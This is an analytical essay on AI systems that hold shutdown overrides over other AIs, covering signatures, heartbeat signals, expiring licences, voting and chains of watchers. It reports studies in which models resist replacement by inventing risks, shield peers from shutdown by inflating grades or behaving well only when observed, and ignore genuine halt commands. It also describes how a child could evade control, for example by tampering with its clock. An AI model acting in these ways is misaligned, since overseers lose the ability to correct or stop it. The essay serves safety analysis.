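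*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how this can happen without an attacker. The agent stores episodes that earned good feedback and later retrieves the ones that resemble its current task, so misleading feedback teaches it misleading lessons. For example, a customer-service agent learns that refunds go with good ratings and starts to offer refunds nobody asked for. In tests with records of this sort, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action with the best record in more than 60% of cases, against the interests of the user or the business. A parent could pick up the same habit. If people praise it in every month of high output, its memory will fill with cases in which leaving the factory running looked like the right choice, and it will press the override less often.

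Someone could also tamper with the parent. Agents that looked for new tools online failed to reject malicious ones nearly 93% of the time. A parent that installs such a tool could give the tool's author control of its override.

These tests mostly measured whether an agent refuses harmful requests, not whether it knows when to halt another AI, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. So the results don't give a value for q, but they answer the objection, because in most of these cases no part broke and nobody attacked the agent.

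Replacing a drifted parent with a fresh copy may not be enough, because a replacement that sees the parent's record can continue the drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models that were told to maximise a fund's profit in a simulated stock market, then sent news and messages that pressed them to favour low emissions instead. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, gradually gave in, while the newer models held to the goal almost perfectly for 30 rounds. The newer models then took over from GPT-4o-mini after its 30 rounds, with its record in view. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure on their own, continued the drift and usually made it worse. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

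Each test used ten runs, and a smaller experiment in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting. Still, a new parent needs the old one's record to know what the child has been doing, and that record may pass on the old parent's fault. A child that starts work with its parent's log would face the same risk.

### Flaws that parent and child share

A parent can pass on a flaw through data unrelated to the flaw. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues demonstrated in 2025, researchers give a model a trait, such as a love of cats, and have it continue lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers may also show a love of cats. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when both models derive from the same original. An AI parent that trains a modified copy of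 itself on text it has written would meet this condition, and it could read every line of that text without finding the flaw.

It is unclear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. If that is correct, a parent could avoid the effect by training its child with a different method.

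The parent may also be too generous when it assesses a child descended from it. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that language models grading other models' answers favoured models trained on data that the graders, or models descended from them, had produced. A score for this favouritism averaged 23.6% when the same model wrote the data and graded the answers, and 19.3% when the data came from a descendant of the grader that had received the same instructions. It fell to 8.9% when the model that wrote the data and the grader only belonged to the same series. An outside examiner would be less exposed to this bias than the parent.

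A parent's answer about whether it is still fit for its job may depend on whether it stands to be replaced. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a model chooses between an existing system and a proposed replacement. It sees the same performance figures twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as the candidate. Some models recommended keeping the existing system when they were in its role and replacing it when they were the candidate. In the first role, they also invented risks, such as trouble integrating a new system, that they dismissed in the second. The bias was strongest when the replacement was less than 2% better, so a parent's own account may be least reliable when it has decayed only slightly.

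### Models in charge of stopping other models

A parent that is working properly might notice a flaw in the AI it built and still not use the override. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a forum post, reports an independent replication of part of a 2026 study by Yujin Potter and colleagues, in which language models made decisions that could shut down another AI. In several tasks, a model graded the other AI's work, which was bad enough to fail, and a failing grade meant shutdown. The model also had a record of how well the two had worked together. The researchers counted how often it inflated the grade, interfered with the shutdown, behaved honestly only when it thought someone was watching, or saved the other AI's files against instructions.

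The repeat study tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and they sometimes protected the other AI. In most tasks they did so more often when the two had a good working history. A child that had served its parent well for a year and then developed a fault would have such a history. If the parent withheld one justified override in four, its catch rate would fall to 60% and its gain to 2.35.

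The post also gives rates for one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of its training. The rates for the four kinds of misconduct added up to 16.3% after the first stage, 17.5% after the second and 15.1% at the end. Although the total changed little, the rate of saving the other AI's files fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while the rate of behaving well only when observed rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. Testing only whether the model saved the other AI's files would have made it look as if training had solved most of the problem.

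The models protected a human employee who faced dismissal about as often as an AI that faced shutdown, which suggests that their behavior isn't solidarity among AIs. More capable models aren't clearly more or less likely to protect their peers. Larger models in one family did so less, though not at every step up in size. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect peers more often and GPT-5.2 less often.

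The evidence is weak. The post gives the number of runs as 50 in one place and 100 in another, another language model did much of the scoring, and the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original study's by more than 20 percentage points. None of the models had built the AI they were judging. A parent that had built the AI might be more protective of it, or might know better what to look for.

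### Whether the child should judge the parent

A child that always obeys will also obey a parent that has gone wrong. Suppose the probability q that the parent has decayed is 0.2, and a decayed parent halts 90% of sound children and no flawed ones. The expected gain from the switch is then 0.8 × 3.35 − 0.2 × 8.3 = 1.02, less than a third of the 3.35 it would be if the parent were certain to be healthy.

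The parent could instead allow the child to ignore a press if the child concludes that the parent has decayed. If sound children always judge this correctly, they keep running when a decayed parent presses the switch, and the switch loses only the 0.2 that went into it. But a flawed child can use the same permission to ignore a healthy parent. If every flawed child does, a healthy parent's switch halts only sound children and loses 0.65, as before.

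| Rule for the child | Gain if the parent is healthy | Gain if it has decayed | Average at q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obey | 3.35 | −8.3 | 1.02 |
| Judge the parent; flawed children never reject a healthy one | 3.35 | −0.2 | 2.64 |
| Judge the parent; flawed children always reject a healthy one | −0.65 | −0.2 | −0.56 |

Permission to judge saves 0.2 × 8.1 = 1.62 by protecting sound children from a decayed parent. If a share r of flawed children misuse that permission, the loss is r × 0.8 × 4 = 3.2r. The saving and the loss are equal when r is about 51%, so permission is worthwhile only if fewer than about half of the flawed children that a healthy parent tries to halt would wrongly refuse to stop.

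This limit falls as the parent becomes more reliable, to about 11% at q = 0.05 and 2% at q = 0.01. A parent with good reason to think it will stay healthy should therefore demand obedience, and permission becomes attractive only as the parent becomes less trustworthy. The figures also assume that sound children never misjudge a decayed parent. If they recognised only half of such parents, the limit at q = 0.2 would fall from 51% to 25%.

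An unwelcome press is evidence that the parent has decayed, but a child can't judge the parent well from it. At q = 0.2, a healthy parent presses on 12.5% of children and a decayed one on 81%, so after a press the parent has probably decayed (a 62% chance). But the chance that the child is flawed has also risen, from 10% to about 24.4%, so continuing to run is worth 0.7557 × 10 − 0.2443 × 50, or about −4.7. A child with the right goal should therefore halt, even though it thinks its parent has probably decayed. It has reason to disobey only if q is above about 30%, which is close to the value at which the parent should have left the switch out.

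Seeing the parent halt other children could give the child better evidence, provided that flaws arise independently, as they might if each child had a different design. In that case, after two other halts, the chance that the parent decayed before pressing the child's own override is already 91%, and a sound child should ignore the press. But if the parent made all three children from the same code, a healthy parent that found a flaw in that code would also halt all three. The child couldn't tell this from decay by counting halts, so it might ignore a healthy parent when its own code is flawed, which is when the override matters most. Nor can the child test the parent completely, because Nayebi's proof that no test can detect every corrupted agent applies to parents as well as to children.

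### Judging the command instead of the parent

*ShutdownMod* tested a smaller version of this dilemma, in which an agent must decide whether a command to halt is genuine. The study inserted such commands into recorded work sessions of seven language models. In the main experiment, a model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first have the system check whether the command carried the operator's signature. In other runs, the command arrived as plain text with nothing to check. The study also planted false commands in files that the models read as part of their work, and the right response to these was to carry on. The table gives the results for one set of command-line tasks.

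| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Stopped by a false command, no signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

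Without a signature, the models that obeyed most readily were generally also the easiest to fool. Qwen never stopped for a false command, but it ignored almost half of the genuine ones. The signature made six of the seven models more obedient on these tasks, some of them much more so.

Models can also use suspicion as an excuse not to stop. Among the responses that failed to stop although a signature was available, 38.6% described the command as suspicious. Most of these came from Qwen, and few of them checked the signature, which would have shown whether the command was genuine. Other models did check and carried on anyway. In sessions recorded from real software developers, 60.8% of the failures to stop came after the model had confirmed the signature. Kimi K3 once confirmed a command and then postponed the halt, saying that it had finished its work but not submitted it. Another model classified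 these stated reasons, which may not be what caused the behaviour.

The rates don't estimate r, the share of flawed children that would misuse permission to judge, because the models had no known flaw and their goals were ordinary programming tasks. The experiment also couldn't detect a model that kept the command from being sent at all.

A signature lets the child reject commands from an impostor who doesn't have the parent's key, but it doesn't show whether the parent is still fit to give commands. A parent whose goals have drifted still has its key, and so does anyone who has taken over the parent completely, so their commands pass the signature check.

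### Obedience in stated circumstances

The designer could also limit obedience in advance to certain circumstances. In Thorstad's statement of the shutdown problem, an agent should halt on request in circumstances C, not try to prevent such requests in C, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. He leaves C open at first because different behaviour may be desirable in different situations. He then takes C to be the circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of comparable size.

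Thorstad's condition would deal with a broken parent surprisingly well, although that isn't his concern. Let C be the case in which the child is flawed and would cause the loss of 50. A child that met the condition perfectly would halt whenever a healthy parent caught its flaw, and would ignore every mistaken press from any parent, healthy or broken. At q = 0.2 this would gain 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 = 3.0. Children that judge the parent accurately gain only 2.64, because they still obey a healthy parent's mistakes.

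But the condition describes only how the child should behave, not how it can recognise C. A child that could reliably tell when it was about to do serious damage would hardly need a parent to halt it. The child with the sign error, which counts damage as a gain, would conclude that it was never in C. If the designer instead defines C as the circumstances in which the parent is healthy, the child again has to judge the parent, which leaves the same opportunity for misuse.

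Thorstad points out that a request to stop is itself informative, especially if it is urgent. This could help the child recognise C, although he allows that it assumes an agent that is neither badly confused about what people want nor indifferent to it. If the parent is an AI, it also assumes that the request still indicates danger. In the running example, the parent that halts only sound children sends requests when there is no danger, and it could mark all of them as urgent.

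C would be more useful if it referred to something that neither AI has to interpret, such as the kind of command. A child might obey any order to halt but not every order to change its goal. It would still halt for a drifted parent and lose 8.3, but that is far less than the 54.2 it could lose to a captor with a full override.

### Updates that block later updates

The limits of 29% and 6% treat the parent's failure as a single event. If the parent recovers, or people repair it, much depends on whether the child will still accept overrides. A forum discussion of corrigibility offers the comparison of a space probe that its operators can reach only by radio. The probe reprograms itself whenever it receives a valid message, so its operators can fix almost any fault and can even change the programming language it accepts. If they choose an awkward language, they can still steer the probe back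 with some trouble, but after an update that doesn't work, it may ignore every later signal, including any repair.

The comparison supported the hope, described earlier, that a nearly corrigible AI can be used to reach a fully corrigible one. An AI that follows instructions only when people ask politely is easy to fix, because someone can politely ask it to follow all instructions. But this depends on the sender as much as on the probe. If a parent with a full override went wrong for a single day, it could send its child an update that made the child stop responding to it. Even if the parent recovered the next day, it would have no override left.

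Such losses add up even if the parent is almost always healthy. Suppose that in any month there is a 1% chance that it decays briefly and sends an update of this kind. At any given moment, it is far more likely to be healthy than the 6% limit requires. But about 11% of children will no longer accept its override after a year, and about 45% after five years. If a decayed parent only halts a child, the child can restart once the parent recovers, provided the halt did no damage. The parent loses the child's output during the halt but keeps its override.

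An update can also leave the child ignoring only some commands. Another participant in the discussion imagined an AI that decides to protect its operator's close friends, even if the operator later falls out with them. When the operator tells it to obey without exception, it agrees but secretly keeps the exception. The first participant replied that a properly corrigible system would work more like the file permissions on a computer, carrying out every command from someone with sufficient authority and openly refusing the rest. The other agreed that an AI with a hidden exception is no longer corrigible, but thought that a system that started out well could still develop one through learning and reflection.

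Some models already fail to follow a plain change of instructions, without any sign of a hidden plan. In one experiment, Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 rounds, then changed the goal in their standing instructions to low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, either because they missed the change or because their record of pursuing profit outweighed it. The version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched. A repaired parent that sends its child a corrected goal therefore can't assume the child is following it just because the child received it.

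## Arrangements that limit the damage from a failed parent

A parent that thinks it might fail can limit the damage in advance by giving up some of its power over the child or by having other systems check its commands. Of the arrangements below, only the chain of watchers comes from the alignment literature. The others come from fault-tolerant computing, which studies how systems keep working when some of their parts fail, and from proposals for locking AI chips.

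### Dividing the power to stop from the power to redirect

The parent can keep the power to halt the child without anyone else's approval, while the child accepts new orders or a new goal only if a person or a second system has also signed them. This mainly limits the damage from capture. A captor with a full override leaves the parent 54.2 worse off, as before, whereas one who can only halt children leaves it 9.2 worse off, by halting every sound child and sparing every flawed one.

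A healthy parent can still repair the children it halts, which raises its gain to 4.6 if the second signer approves every repair. The table shows the highest probability of capture at which the override is still worthwhile.

| How often the second signer approves a captor's orders | Highest chance of capture at which the override pays |
|---|---|
| Never | 33% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 50% | 13% |
| Always | 8% |

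A signer that approves everything adds no protection, and a person who gets hundreds of requests a day may approve nearly all of them. A signer that is too strict does less harm, since blocking one good repair in five would reduce the healthy parent's gain only from 4.6 to 4.35.

Transport engineers have long used a similar division. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes railway signals around Gothenburg that were controlled by two separate programs and turned red if the programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. In both cases, either program could stop the action. This works because a train can wait at a red signal and the aircraft can land without the system, so a factory using the same arrangement needs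 an equally safe way to halt.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the keys that unlock AI chips. It also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that someone who steals one key controls only one batch. A parent could likewise use a separate key for each child.

Dividing the powers doesn't help against a drifted parent that halts 90% of sound children. Halting never needs a second signature, so the loss of 8.3 remains. It also doesn't help if the parent fails to halt a flawed child. The division only works if the child checks both signatures honestly, a task well suited to the small shutdown module that the parent can verify.

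### Stopping on silence

If the parent may crash or lose contact, it can send the child a regular signal and have the child halt when the signal stops. A child that runs unwatched is worth (1 − e)V − eL on average, and a halted one is worth 0. Stopping on silence therefore pays only if

e > V/(V + L) = 10/60 = 1/6

This is the same as the earlier limit for building a child without a switch, because a silent parent leaves the child without one. In the running example, e is 0.1, so the unwatched child is worth 4, and the rule loses that value whenever the parent crashes. But a child with a 40% chance of a flaw is worth −14 unwatched. Without the rule, such a child is worth building only if the chance of silence is below about 10%. With the rule, that limit rises to about 88%.

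The calculation assumes that silence from the parent is equally likely whether the child is flawed or sound. If flawed children cut off communication with their parent, silence is evidence of a flaw, and the child should respond to it as it would to a button press. At e = 0.1, halting is the better choice if silence is more than 1.8 times as likely with a flawed child as with a sound one.

The rule also removes a flawed child's reason to cut the line, since cutting it would halt the child. Suppose that, without the rule, one flawed child in ten would cut the line and escape every press. In the running example, the rule is then worth adopting as long as the chance of an innocent outage is below about 9%, even though e is below 1/6.

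The rule has a precedent in fault-tolerant computing. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals who must act on a commander's order and who retreat if no order arrives. The paper notes that a receiver can detect a missing message only by waiting for a fixed time. The receiver must know the longest time a message can take, and its clock must roughly agree with the sender's. For example, if the parent is due to send a signal at noon, the signal can take up to two minutes to arrive, and the clocks may differ by one minute, the child should wait until 12:03 before treating it as missing.

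A child that controls its own clock could slow it down and wait much longer. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) notes that AI chips probably have several clocks, and that comparing them might reveal tampering. The signal also needs a signature, or the child could send it to itself.

If an AI stops whenever its parent's signal goes silent, anyone who can jam the line can shut down the factory. This rule also doesn't protect against a parent that has drifted but still sends its signal on time.

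### Permission that expires

The parent could instead give the child permission to run for a limited period and renew it regularly. The closest existing designs are for AI chips, with a government or company in the parent's place. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a licence is a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computing. Once the chip has used that amount, it shuts down or slows until it gets another licence. *Near-Term Enforcement* numbers each licence, and the chip accepts only licences with higher numbers than any it has used, so nobody can use a licence twice.

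A child that runs on expiring permission tolerates short outages better than one that stops when it loses contact with its parent. If the parent grants permission for a week at a time and renews it daily, the child can keep running through almost six days without contact. For this reason, *Embedded Off-Switches* recommends licences that last for days, and it suggests satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup.

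But a flawed child that ignores an order to halt can keep running until its permission expires. If it would do its 50 units of damage evenly over a month, a remaining week of permission allows about 12 of them. A shorter period reduces this damage but makes accidental halts more likely. It helps to measure permission in computing used instead of days, because a child that works faster then has to ask again sooner.

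The parent must also decide how closely to review the child before each renewal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that renewal could be automatic in normal conditions and refused only in high-risk ones. For an AI parent, automatic renewal would only show that the parent was still running. Reviewing the child each time would give the parent more chances to catch a flaw, but also to halt a sound child by mistake.

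Expiry need not stop everything. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a device without a licence could still do some basic, safe things. A factory program might keep the furnaces at a safe temperature but start no new work. Suppose a sound child in this mode earns 3 and a flawed one does 5 of damage. Switching to this mode when contact ends is then better than continuing normal work if e is above 7/52, or about 13.5%. This is slightly below the 1/6 threshold for a full stop.

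If the factory's computers run only programs with current permission, expiry also stops helpers that the child built without a switch. A command sent to the child would reach those helpers only if the child passed it on. For expiry to stop them all, the child must have no access to other computers.

An attacker who steals the signing key can renew flawed children indefinitely. If the parent loses the key, no child can run, so *Embedded Off-Switches* recommends keeping backups in several places, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

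### Voting among copies of the parent

Three copies of the parent can run side by side, with the child acting on a command only if at least two of them send it. If each copy has decayed independently with probability 0.1, the chance of a bad majority is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

A single parent with a 10% chance of decay exceeds the 6% limit for a full override, but a majority vote among three copies stays well below it. If a bad majority does as much damage as a captor, voting turns an average loss of 2.4 into an average gain of about 1.7, before deducting anything for the extra copies. Each copy's chance of decay could rise to about 15% before the override did more harm than good on average.

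Voting also corrects mistakes by healthy parents if their alarms' errors are independent. Requiring two votes out of three would halt 89.6% of flawed children and only 0.7% of sound ones. The gain from a killswitch would rise from 3.35 to 4.21, again before subtracting anything for the copies.

The best number of votes depends on the damage at stake. If one vote were enough to halt the child, the gain would be 3.48, because the three copies together would halt about 14% of sound children. But one vote would be the better rule if a flawed child did more than about 127 of damage instead of 50. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) describes a self-driving car with five modules. Four classify an object on the road as a plastic bag and one classifies it as a person, so the car drives on. A single vote to brake may deserve more weight when driving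 on could kill someone and braking loses only a few seconds. A parent could require one vote to halt a child and two to redirect it.

All these figures assume that the copies fail independently. If they share a design flaw, all three fail together and voting gives no protection. Suppose instead that a shared cause makes all three decay in 5% of cases, and that they otherwise decay independently, with each copy's total risk still 10%. The chance of a bad majority is then 5.8%, almost the whole 6% allowance.

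Using different designs may not solve this, because even programs written by different people tend to fail together. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities independently write the same missile-defence program, and ran each version on a million test cases. Most of the programs were very reliable, but on some inputs eight of them failed. According to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent.

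*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. The 48 programs that passed the entry test came from five agent systems and were written in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with an expected 115. Most of the faulty programs drew a circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs had failures, and in 87 of those pairs, both failed on exactly the same inputs.

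Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases for a single program to 131 for a vote among three. But without one very poor program, the single-program average would have been about 173. Voting was good at cancelling a failure confined to one program. It was much less useful against failures that programs shared, which caused the vote to fail in 419 cases in the worst group of three.

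Choosing better models may increase the overlap in their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while a third would be expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the correlations between forecasting errors by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind ranged from 0.74 to 0.82.

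Neither study tested decisions about halting another AI, so the overlap could be larger or smaller for those decisions. But three parents that work towards the same mistaken goal will agree to act on it, however differently they reason. Voting therefore protects much better against tampering with one copy than against a mistake in the goal all the copies were given.

### How many faulty members a group can tolerate

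A captured parent may send different orders to different recipients. Suppose it tells the factory program to run and the furnace program to halt, and the furnace program reports its order to the factory program. The factory program would receive the same report if the parent were working correctly and the furnace program were misreporting its order, so it can't tell whether the parent or the furnace program is faulty.

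Lamport and his coauthors require that all healthy recipients follow the same order, and that they follow the sender's order if the sender is healthy. They proved that, with ordinary messages, no procedure can guarantee this in a group of three if one member is faulty. A group needs at least 3m + 1 members to cope with m faulty ones, so more than two thirds must be healthy. In a group of four, each recipient tells the other two what it heard from the sender, then follows the majority of the three versions it has.

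Unforgeable signatures make the problem easier. If the parent signs two contradictory orders, the recipients can compare them, recognise that the parent is faulty, and both halt by default. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) introduced the problem, and Lamport writes in a note on the paper that, with signatures, 2m + 1 processors are enough to tolerate m faulty ones.

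The vote among three parents is consistent with this. If one child counts the votes, it can't receive conflicting totals, and two healthy parents outvote a bad one. The stricter limit matters when several programs must act alike, as in a factory with many helpers.

Healthy parents also need the same information. A flawed child could send each of the three a different report, leading them to disagree about whether to halt it. The parents could use the generals' procedure to settle on one version of the report, but Lamport and colleagues point out that agreeing on an input doesn't make it true. To check the report, the parents would need their own sensors in the factory.

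The procedure needs many more messages to tolerate more faults. By the paper's formula, four members that tolerate one fault may send 6 messages to settle a single order, seven that tolerate two may send 120, and ten that tolerate three may send 3,024, although they can combine some of these. deVadoss and Artzt, who recommend this approach for AI systems, accept that it delays decisions. They also note that a vote requires comparable outputs, so the designer may have to reduce them to a short list of commands, which could include "halt" but not a rewritten goal.

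### Checking that the parent is unchanged

The child could store a fingerprint of the parent's code and obey only a parent whose code matches it. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from the code, and almost any change to the code changes the number. *Near-Term Enforcement* describes a related check, in which a chip verifies its own low-level software before it looks for a licence.

Checking the parent's code against a stored fingerprint detects changes made by an intruder. If the parent was flawed from the start, the check misses the flaw because the fingerprint was taken from the flawed code. It can also miss drift that comes through memory, as in the coding agent whose notes on past successes made it more willing to write harmful code.

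The child also needs a trustworthy way to take the parent's fingerprint. If it just asks the parent, anyone who has captured the parent can reply with the old fingerprint. Separate hardware has to measure the code the parent is actually running and sign the result.

The fingerprint check conflicts with learning. If a parent stores what it learns in its own program, the first thing it learns changes its fingerprint, and the child stops obeying it. If the parent stays fixed, its alarm may become less effective as the child changes. Suppose its catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, which reduces a healthy parent's gain from 3.35 to 1.35. Staying fixed is then worthwhile only if the chance of capture is above about 3.6% with a full override, or about 18% with a killswitch.

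A compromise is to let the parent learn but have a person or a second system approve each new fingerprint. This again divides powers, but the second signer judges changes to the parent instead of orders to the child. That is harder because the signer has to predict how the changed parent will use the override.

The designer must also decide what the child does when the check fails. The child then has no valid parent, so the 1/6 limit applies unless the failure is evidence about the child. In the running example, the child should keep operating until someone restores the parent.

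### A chain of watchers

Armstrong's *Chaining God* (2007) proposes supervision through a chain of AIs. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *AGI Chaining*, people first build an AI that they can understand well enough to trust. That AI checks a somewhat more capable one, which checks a still more capable one, and so on. A person, a parent and a child more capable than the parent form a short chain.

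In a message also titled *Chaining God*, Armstrong (2008) explains how people could guide an AI far beyond their understanding. People are bad at predicting where a set of moral rules would lead but good at judging whether the result is acceptable, so the most capable AI works out the consequences and people judge them. The AIs in between check that the most capable AI is trustworthy. In a later seminar abstract, Armstrong described the aim as reducing the problem of making an AI friendly to the "somewhat easier problem of trust".

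Unlike the other arrangements, the chain covers the case where the parent's original goal was wrong, because a person can notice the mistake. If any AI in the chain says it is untrustworthy, or another AI says so, the chain collects diagnostic information and people start over. They also start over if the chain passes its integrity checks but behaves badly. If the chain refuses to shut down and can stop people from shutting it down, they can only negotiate with it.

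These rules make progress slow and cautious. Each AI can improve only as far as the one below it can follow, and every restart returns to an AI that people can understand. False alarms add to the delay. If each of ten watchers independently raises a false alarm 5% of the time, about 40% of attempts end in a needless restart. According to *AGI Chaining*, Armstrong thought the method unlikely to produce anything close to the best possible future.

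Adding links to the chain narrows the gap in ability at each link, which makes each one less likely to break, but every link has to hold. If each of five links independently holds with probability 0.9, the whole chain holds with probability 0.59. Engels and colleagues use the Elo formula to calculate the number of links that best balances these two effects.

Suppose the AI at the top is 800 points more capable than the first watcher. In the table's first case, the task favours watching, so each watcher has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. In the second case, watchers have no such advantage. Every point of difference in ability then counts against the watcher. The numbers are invented, but the formula comes from the paper.

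| Links | Chain holds if the task favours the watcher | Chain holds if it favours neither side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

When checking an AI is easier than fooling its checker, adding links to a chain in which each AI checks the next helps up to a point. When it isn't easier, extra links only add places where the chain can fail, and Engels and colleagues prove that a single link is then best. Treating the links as independent is also optimistic, especially if each AI wrote the next and passed on its own blind spots.

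The most dangerous break is one that nobody notices. If the fifth AI deceives the fourth, the fourth reports that all is well, and each AI below it honestly passes the report on until it reaches the person, who has no reason to restart anything. *AGI Chaining* concludes that if this happens, "we're probably doomed". People could test for such breaks by planting a known flaw in one of the upper AIs and seeing whether a warning reaches them. But they can plant only flaws they understand, and the chain exists because the AIs at the top may have flaws that people don't understand.
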